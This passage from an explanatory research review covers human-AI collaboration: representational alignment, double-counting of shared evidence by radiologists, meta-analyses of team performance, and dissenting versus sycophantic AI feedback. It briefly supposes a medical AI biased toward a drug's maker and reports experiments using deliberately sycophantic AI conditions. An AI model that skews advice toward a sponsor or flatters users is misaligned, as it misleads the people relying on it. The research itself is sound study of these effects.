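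A person may be unable to tell whether a partner differs from them in information or in goals. When a medical AI recommends an unfamiliar drug, it may have information the doctor lacks, or it may be biased towards the drug's maker. Lee's participants could tell from the totals that a partner was misaligned, and refused it. The doctor has no such totals, and would have to ask for the evidence behind the recommendation or compare it with advice from an AI with a different sponsor.

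## Does performance rise steadily as humans and AI become more similar?

Partners who share a goal can still benefit from their differences, so an AI that sees the world as much like a person as possible may not be the best partner. Several studies have measured how performance changes with the degree of similarity. In the first to find a clear exception to a steady rise, the models most similar to people performed best, but the least similar models did better than those in the middle.

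### Measuring similarity with three animals

That study measured representational alignment, which compares people's ratings of how alike things are with how close together the same things lie in a model's internal encoding. Here are some invented ratings from 0 to 10:

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and shark | 7 | 6 |
| Dolphin and dog | 4 | 3 |
| Shark and dog | 1 | 4 |

Three items allow three comparisons. The person and the model both rate the dolphin as more similar to the shark than to the dog, and the shark as more similar to the dolphin than to the dog. They disagree about the dog, which the person rates as more similar to the dolphin than to the shark (4 against 1) and the model rates as more similar to the shark than to the dolphin (4 against 3). They agree on two of the three comparisons, so their alignment is 0.67. With n items there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 comparisons,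 or 360 for ten items.

The correlation between the two columns is 0.65 using the ratings themselves and 0.5 using only their rank order. These correlations aren't on the same scale as the share of comparisons on which the ratings agree, because two unrelated sets of ratings would have a correlation of about 0 but agree on about half the comparisons.

### Why the middle can be worst

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Only Alice can see a new object. She tells Bob where it belongs by comparing it with objects they both know, for example by saying that it is more like a shark than a dog. If they disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, that share of her answers will be wrong from Bob's point of view. The effect is the same as a bad telephone line that randomly turns some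 of her yeses into noes. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

One bit is the information in a fully reliable yes or no.

| Comparisons on which they agree | Useful information per answer | Answers needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0 bits | no number is enough |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 |
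| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |

At 50% agreement, the teacher's answers are no more useful to Bob than coin tosses. At 0%, every answer is wrong for him, so he can reverse them all and learn as fast as he would from a perfectly aligned teacher. In the same way, you can use directions from a friend who always confuses left and right, once you know about it. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with learning slowest at 50% agreement, whereas the team in the reliance model's example did best with middling agreement.

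The high performance on the left side of the U depends on Bob knowing that Alice's answers tend to be reversed. If they agree on only 10% of comparisons and he takes her answers at face value, she will mislead him on the other 90%.

### The test on 491 vision models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They then looked at three abilities. The first was few-shot learning, which is learning new categories from 1 to 80 examples of each. The second was robustness to domain shift, which is recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches. The third was recognising objects in natural adversarial images, ordinary photographs that fool most models.

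For the last two abilities, they compared the average accuracy of the five most aligned models, the five closest to average and the five least aligned:

| Test | Most aligned | Near average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |

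Accuracy dips in the middle of every row, but each figure is based on only five models. The analysis of all 491 models uses the square of each model's distance from the average alignment score, measured in standard deviations. A model two standard deviations above or below the average gets a 4. If the relation is U-shaped, this squared distance should predict performance better than alignment does.

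A model's distance from medium alignment predicted its performance under domain shift slightly better than plain alignment did, and it also had a significant positive correlation with few-shot learning. It was a worse predictor than plain alignment for performance on the photographs that fool most models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore report a U-shape for domain shift and few-shot learning, but not for those photographs.

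Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example per category, which is a lot for one measure. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothes, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used to measure alignment.

The experiment fits the theory less closely than the matching shapes suggest. The theory's lowest point is at 50% agreement, but the test puts it at the models' average alignment. Even one of the least aligned of the 491 models could agree with people on more than half the comparisons, and reversing its answers would then make things worse.

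Differences in model design may also explain part of the U shape. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. Almost all the MobileNets had low to medium alignment and learned poorly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted their correlations for accuracy on a standard image test, but this can't remove every difference between families.

The models also worked alone. A model that recognises sketches well may add nothing to a team if the person recognises them too, so the relationship between a model's similarity to humans and its own performance may not hold for the pair.

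### Teaching people and other later tests

The closest later test of joint performance is *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), in which 480 people learned from machine teachers. Students were generally more accurate when the teacher's representations were closer to theirs. A teacher with an alignment of 0.3 and no errors had about the same results as one with an alignment of 0.8 that was wrong 40% of the time. The effect of teacher errors was calculated after the experiment. The ranking of the more aligned teachers was less clear when each category formed a column, an arrangement that people didn't seem to expect.

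Apart from these exceptions, the results suggest that performance rises as humans and AI become more similar, rather than following a U-shaped curve. This may be because the students took the teacher's labels at face value. A machine-learning system can learn from examples that certain signals are reversed, but a person has little reason to suspect a teacher of reversing them.

*DevBench* (2024) also found that AI models that were more accurate on language tasks tended to respond more like people. The less accurate models responded more like younger children, and the more accurate ones more like older children and adults, so a model's similarity to people depends on the age group it is compared with. Response similarity is closer to judgement agreement than to representational alignment. Some of the correlation is probably automatic, because adults usually know the right answer, so a more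 accurate model will match them more often.

These studies support the right side of the U but provide little evidence about the left. A better test would change one model's alignment while keeping its design the same. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) provides a way to do this through extra training, which made every vision model tested more aligned with people.

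Work on newer models also suggests that the relation depends on the test. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) measured how closely language models' representations matched those of vision models, rather than people's. This alignment had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on ARC, a set of science questions, but no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The paper attributes the difference to mathematical reasoning depending less on the kind of knowledge that language and images share.

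### Shared and unique information

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested the role of shared knowledge by controlling how much information two sources of data had in common. In their artificial datasets, the right answer always depended on the same number of features, but they varied how many of those features were unique to one source rather than shared by both. They trained a separate model on each source and measured the alignment between the two models.

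When the sources held the same information, more aligned models performed better. As the share of unique information grew, the typical correlation between alignment and performance fell towards zero, and in some runs it became negative. Deeper models still tended to perform better, but alignment no longer tracked that improvement.

Suppose one model is given a transcript of someone sarcastically saying "great, thanks", and another is given the recording. If the audio model represents only the words, it will match the text model closely but miss the sarcasm. Learning to detect tone makes it better at judging emotion but less like the text model.

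Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. Each range below covers the different pairings of video, sound and text:

| Task | Correlation between alignment and performance |
|---|---|
| Identifying a digit from an image and a recording | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| Detecting humour | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| Judging sentiment | −0.37 to 0.29 |
| Judging emotion | −0.37 to −0.15 |

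A picture of a seven and a recording of the word "seven" both identify the digit, so two good models should end up with much the same information. In the other tasks, the words, voice and face can each provide different information.

No people took part, but a person and an AI can also have some information in common and some that only one of them has. For example, a radiologist and an AI may have the same X-ray, but only the radiologist knows that the patient has had a cough for a month.

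### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared information can mislead people who underestimate how much is shared. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%. If the AI has merely repeated the doctor's evidence, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent will be far too confident.

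Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found signs of this mistake among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of conditions from chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without predictions from an AI trained only on X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues scored these estimates against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

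The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never had, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. They did better when the AI gave a confident prediction that a condition was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain.

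To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists updated their beliefs. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own reading of the X-ray, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve.

Treating the AI's prediction as new evidence can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the chance at 50% for this patient, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the usual rate, a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will raise the estimate to 79%. But if the AI's 30% comes from the same X-ray, it may be a reason to lower the estimate. If the radiologist gives the prediction the low weight found in the best-fitting model, the estimate rises only to 59%, a smaller mistake in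 the same direction. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where ideal reasoning would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the assessments by the effect double-counting should have. In the 25% where double-counting should do no harm, the AI reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI raised the error by 0.042 in the 22.5% where double-counting should push radiologists the wrong way, and by 0.032 in the rest. These effects almost cancel out, which explains how an accurate AI could change many estimates without reducing the overall average error.

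### Would a weaker but independent AI help?

One way to avoid double-counting is to give people an AI that uses different evidence. According to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a discussion with radiology study researcher Alex Moehring, a slightly weaker AI can sometimes improve the team if it learned from information independent of what the person sees. The radiology results can't show this, because the radiologists worked with only one AI and it used the same X-rays they did. Interviewed for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring said developers might train an AI on what people overlook.

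There is a good theoretical case for it. In the model by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, a person estimates a quantity and treats the AI's information as independent. The average squared error is

1/T + 2λA/T²

Here A is the precision of the AI's information, which rises with its accuracy. T is the total precision of the AI's information, the person's information and what was known beforehand. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The second term is the loss due to overlap.

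Suppose the person's information and the prior knowledge each have a precision of 1, so the person working alone has an error of 0.50. One AI has a precision of 1.2 but an overlap of 80%, while another has a precision of 0.8 and no overlap.

| Average squared error | Stronger AI, 80% overlap | Weaker AI, no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Person who ignores the overlap, with AI | 0.50 | 0.36 |
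| Person who allows for the overlap, with AI | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Someone who double-counts gets no help from the stronger AI but a lot from the weaker one. Avoiding double-counting accounts for only about a third of that difference. The rest comes from the new information the weaker AI provides, which would make it the better partner even for someone who reasoned perfectly.

If the AI's precision stays at 1.2, the error of a person who ignores overlap rises from 0.31 with no overlap to 0.43 at 50% and 0.50 at 80%. So in this model, the team does steadily worse as the AI's information becomes more like the person's.

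Other theoretical work also supports choosing an AI for how it differs from the person, rather than for accuracy alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that if an AI tends to be right where the person is wrong, the person can use strategies that guarantee an improvement. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) concludes, as Bansal and colleagues did, that the most accurate AI is generally not the best one to train for human use.

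How much this matters depends on the amount of overlap in practice, which can be small. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,199 answers from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. They estimated an overlap of 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The overlap was about 20% in maths and close to zero in moral reasoning.

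AI raised people's accuracy from 61% to 82%, and people did not completely ignore overlap. Their larger mistake was giving the AI's information only about 28% of the weight it should have had. Correcting this in a simulation raised accuracy with GPT-4o by another 2.6 percentage points.

Low trust can also protect people from double-counting. In Kong and colleagues' model, if a person ignores overlap, a weak AI harms them only when the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2. That threshold is 50% for a person who gives the AI full weight, but 86% at the level of trust measured in the study. The estimated overlaps were far below both thresholds. Overlap could be much higher when a radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiology results may be a better guide to such cases than quiz results.

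Researchers could test this directly by giving the same radiologists two AIs, one trained on the X-rays they can see and a slightly weaker one trained on blood tests they can't. Telling half of the radiologists how much each AI's evidence overlaps with their own would help show how much of the benefit comes from new information and how much comes from no longer counting the same X-ray evidence twice.

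## How does the answer change with the kind of task?

The radiologists and quiz takers were answering questions with a right answer. A partner who suggests a different approach might be more useful for tasks without one, such as writing an advertisement or a short story. There is little evidence for this so far. In recent experiments, critical or dissenting AIs have sometimes led people to revise more, but none has clearly made the finished work better.

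The kind of task has a clearer effect on whether a person and an AI gain anything by working together. The best evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, one from 2024 and one from October 2026. In both, the pair usually did better than the person alone, but not better than the better of the two working alone. Neither meta-analysis recorded how closely the AI's goals or judgements matched the person's, so they provide only indirect evidence about alignment.

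### The stronger partner matters

The 2024 review *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Each effect size is the pair's average result minus the better partner's average result alone, divided by the standard deviation. A value of −0.5 means the pair did half a standard deviation worse than the better partner alone.

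| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Only about 10% of the papers covered content creation, according to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

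The reviewers suggest that creating something usually takes some inspiration and a lot of routine work, which an AI can take over. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually had the final say. Only three experiments divided the job between them in advance, which is too few to test this explanation.

Whether the human or the AI was stronger mattered even more. One study in the review used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. The last column below shows how often at least one partner would be right if their mistakes were unrelated. A person who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would reach that score.

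| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

On hotel reviews, people would have got the same result by following the AI on a random 78% of cases. On birds, they must have had some idea when the AI was right, because choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's could not have taken them above 81% accuracy. The reviewers hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

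If an AI always gave the person's own answer, the pair would lose all the help that people were getting from the AI. Their accuracy would fall by 14 points to 55% on hotel reviews, and by 9 points to 81% on birds. Across the review, this help averaged 0.64 standard deviations, and it was larger (0.74) when the AI was the stronger partner. Complete agreement on judgements therefore does the most harm when the AI is better at the task. It may do less harm in creative work, where an AI that shares all of the person's opinions can still write the draft.

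### What the newer studies change

The 2024 review found a loss of 0.23 standard deviations overall but, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier review, found a larger loss of 0.35. The margins of error overlap, though, and leaving out 8 outlying experiments reduces the newer figure to 0.20.

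The update also makes the contrast between decisions and creation harder to interpret. In the newer experiments, AI was much better than people at decisions but about as good as people at creating content. Part of the loss on decision tasks may come from the AI tending to be the stronger partner, rather than from the tasks having a right answer. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, which fits the reviewers' explanation for creative work. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

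People may also need a chance to learn how good their AI partner is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review. It found tentative evidence that pairs did better in studies where people found out whether their answers were right. With this feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with pairs outperforming the better partner working alone. Without it, they were associated with pairs doing worse than that partner. This is consistent with earlier evidence that feedback helps people judge an AI by its accuracy rather than by how often it agrees with them.

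Even on questions with a right answer, a person and an AI together can do better than either alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. GPT-4o raised their performance by an average of 24 percentage points. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which they could not have done by simply accepting its answers. The paper attributes this to skills such as drawing useful information out of the AI and checking it for errors.

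### Matching personalities in advertising teams

Making ads has no right answer, but people can rate the ads and advertisers can count the clicks. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 1,258 people an AI partner with a randomly chosen personality. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's year-end report in a shared workspace, where both could edit the text and images but only the person could submit an ad.

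Participants first answered a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A prompt then set each trait to high or low in the AI, a version of GPT-4o, giving 32 possible personalities. The prompts changed the AI's writing style only slightly, and the high and low versions of each trait differed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation on measures of that style.

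Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 finished ads on their text, their image and how likely they would be to click. The table lists every pairing that significantly changed at least one of these ratings:

| Person | AI traits that raised quality | AI traits that lowered quality |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Conscientious | Agreeable |
| Conscientious | Conscientious, open | Agreeable |
| Extraverted | Extraverted | Conscientious |
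| Agreeable | None | Extraverted, open |
| Neurotic | None | Conscientious |

Similar pairs did somewhat better than dissimilar ones. Both same-trait pairings in the table raised quality, while six of the eight mixed pairings lowered it. But matching on openness, agreeableness or neuroticism made no significant difference, and open people wrote better text with a conscientious AI. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are "too coarse" to explain which pairings work.

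The largest effect was on extraverted people working with a conscientious AI. Their ads scored 0.39 standard deviations lower, or about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale. In this pairing and the next two worst, the AI pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more than when the same trait was set to low. An AI that is too compliant may therefore make ads worse, but the experiment didn't vary compliance separately. The pairings had no significant effect on how people rated the teamwork, so those ratings would not have shown which pairings produced poor ads.

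Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X. Ads rated one standard deviation higher for their text had a 7.0% higher click-through rate, and ads rated one standard deviation higher for image quality had a 3.9% lower cost per click. Multiplying 0.39 by 7.0%, Ju and Aral estimate that the worst pairing changes the click-through rate by about 2.7%, or 27 clicks for an ad that would otherwise get 1,000. This estimate combines two separate results and is not a measured effect of personality on clicks. Ju and Aral cofounded a company that provides AI personalisation, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

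Every AI in the experiment had the same job as its partner, to make good ads for the think tank, so the experiment tested personality match rather than goal alignment. The results suggest that partners who share a goal can still work together well or badly depending on their styles, but can't show what happens when the goals differ.

### When everyone's ideas grow more alike

In open-ended work, each person's result can improve while the results become more alike. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case from toy design, in which only 6% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those they produced without it. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

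*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines how this depends on the way people and AI divide the work. People wrote very short stories or came up with scientific hypotheses, with or without AI. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested a massive cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy and an artist erasing an illusion. Three answers from the AI all involved dark matter, as a drifting sheet, a sheet of feeding organisms or a living wave.

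To measure diversity, the researchers calculated how much two answers differ on average. Let P be the average difference between two answers from people working alone, A the average between two answers made with AI, and B the average between one of each. If a share x of people use the AI, the diversity of the whole collection is

(1 − x)² × P + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

If P is 1, A is 0.9 and B is 1.1, diversity is 1 when nobody uses the AI, 1.03 when half do and 0.9 when everyone does. A few AI-assisted answers add variety because they differ from what people write alone, but as more people use the AI, their answers mostly resemble one another. Several of the curves in the study peaked at a middle level of use. Nguyen and colleagues simulated these levels by mixing answers from separate groups rather than observing people choose whether to use AI.

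When people copied the AI's answer, quality rose most and effort fell most, but diversity also fell most. When everyone took ideas from the AI and wrote the answer themselves, diversity was higher than without AI for hypotheses and only slightly lower for stories. Diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answer. It usually increased when the AI drew on five models and a range of personas instead of one model.

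Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, found a similar contrast when 486 people thought of new uses for car sensors. One AI rewrote people's ideas. Experts from the car industry judged the resulting ideas substantially better, but the ideas were less diverse and people felt less ownership of them. Another AI asked questions that prompted people to develop their ideas further, which also raised quality but didn't reduce diversity or ownership. A second experiment, with 640 people working on product ideas, confirmed the findings.

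The experiment also included an AI that gave suggestions and left the person to improve the idea. Maier and colleagues classify both questions and suggestions as human-led, and contrast them with an AI that rewrites ideas itself. Their comparison is therefore about who develops the idea, not whether the AI agrees with it.

None of these experiments varied how closely the AI matched each person's goals, so they can't show whether better goal alignment would make the narrowing worse. It might even reduce the narrowing, because assistants that each wrote for their own user's taste could produce more varied results than a single model giving everyone the answer it tends to give.

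Differences between people and AI can also help them search. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) used a creative task with an objective measure of success, and mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI agents. People explored widely, while the AI agents concentrated on areas that already looked promising. Combining two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, brought a similar benefit, but these groups performed worse overall than those that included people.

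People are not always the stronger partner in creative work. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), pairs of AI agents acting as idea generator and evaluator produced more creative ideas than human pairs or a single AI. If AI is now stronger on some creative tasks too, the gains that the 2024 review found for creating content may not last, since human-AI pairs in that review tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the person.

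### Does a dissenting AI improve the final product?

If early divergence keeps people from settling on an approach too soon, an AI that disagrees should lead to better work when there are many approaches to choose from. *When AI Says No* (Bouter and Saunders, 2025) tested something close to this with 22 people. Each wrote three endings for a short story, got feedback from an AI instructed to either dissent or conform, and then wrote three more endings. Three experts ranked the final endings by creativity.

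On average, the experts ranked the endings from the dissent group higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.111). The test looked for a difference only in the expected direction, and one that allowed for either direction would give a p-value of about 0.22. The difference was significant for only one of the three experts. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a useful effect of dissent.

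In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) looked more closely at how people respond to dissent. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first round, one group just reflected on their work, another read steps for thinking about conflicts between the people involved, and the third faced an AI that raised blunt objections on behalf of those people.

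| Average per student, second round | Reflection | Written steps | Dissenting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |

Some of the edits addressed real weaknesses. One student had planned for an algorithm to merge duplicate reports. The AI objected that residents might feel the city was ignoring their efforts, so the student changed the design to add each resident's name to the existing report. Another student deleted two features that gave priority to the most active users, after the AI warned that the site could become a popularity contest.

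Students edited significantly more with either the AI or the written steps than with reflection alone. The difference between the AI and the written steps was not significant, so thinking about other people's objections may matter more than having an AI raise them. Students in all three groups reported little change in the direction of their design. The groups also gave themselves similar ratings for meeting the design goal, and nobody else judged the finished proposals. Han and Martelaro therefore show that dissent can prompt more edits to a design, but not whether those edits improve it.

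Naveed and Fain (2026) studied a more routine task in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 198 people write two emails, one about a wrong order and one about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a draft, got feedback on it from an AI and then revised the draft. The AI was instructed to be candid, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or was given no special instructions. On a standard test, the candid version agreed with users' stated views 54.8% of the time and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%.

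The final emails were about equally good in all four groups, although people added more words with the candid AI than with the mildly sycophantic one. Compared with the ordinary AI, the candid one changed the final score by 0.03 points on a 0–5 scale (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18). A large benefit is therefore unlikely for this task, although an AI graded the emails. Naveed and Fain suggest that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. A complaint about headphones also leaves little to explore, so candour may help more with harder work.

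In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions of the AI. They rated the candid version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The instructions changed both how much the AI agreed and how warmly it spoke, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement.

In all three of these experiments on people's own writing or designs, the AI offered criticism only after the person had produced a first version, when they may already have settled on an approach. The experiments therefore test whether dissent improves a draft. They don't test the claim about premature convergence, which concerns how people choose an approach before drafting. To test that claim, researchers would need to introduce disagreement before the first draft for some people and after it for others, and have independent judges rate the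 results.

### Which kinds of task still lack a test

The table separates tasks by whether they have a right answer, which partner is stronger, and how much there is to explore. The last column covers only this section's experiments on disagreement or dissent.

| Kind of task | Does the pair beat the better partner? | Does more disagreement help? |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, AI stronger | Usually not, in the 2024 review | No test |
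| Right answer, person stronger | Usually, in the 2024 review | No test |
| Open-ended, little to explore | No direct test | No clear effect on emails (Naveed and Fain) |
| Open-ended, many approaches | Perhaps, in the 2024 review | Unclear for stories (Bouter and Saunders); more edits but no independent quality ratings for designs (Han and Martelaro) |
| Creative search with a measurable best result | Mixed groups did best in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* | No test |

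The earlier experiments on judgement agreement help fill the gap for questions with a right answer, but they examine how agreement affects reliance and accuracy, not whether that effect differs between kinds of task. To measure that difference, researchers would need to test the same AI at several levels of agreement on both decisions and creative work. No study in the table tests goal alignment, because even the dissenting AIs were meant to help people do the task well.

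Real jobs also combine several kinds of task. When the designer and the AI make the kettle page, choosing an approach is open-ended, but whether the kettle works on a foreign voltage has a right answer. The designer might want the AI to ask questions while they choose an approach, contradict them if they get the voltage wrong, and follow their instructions closely when laying out the page.
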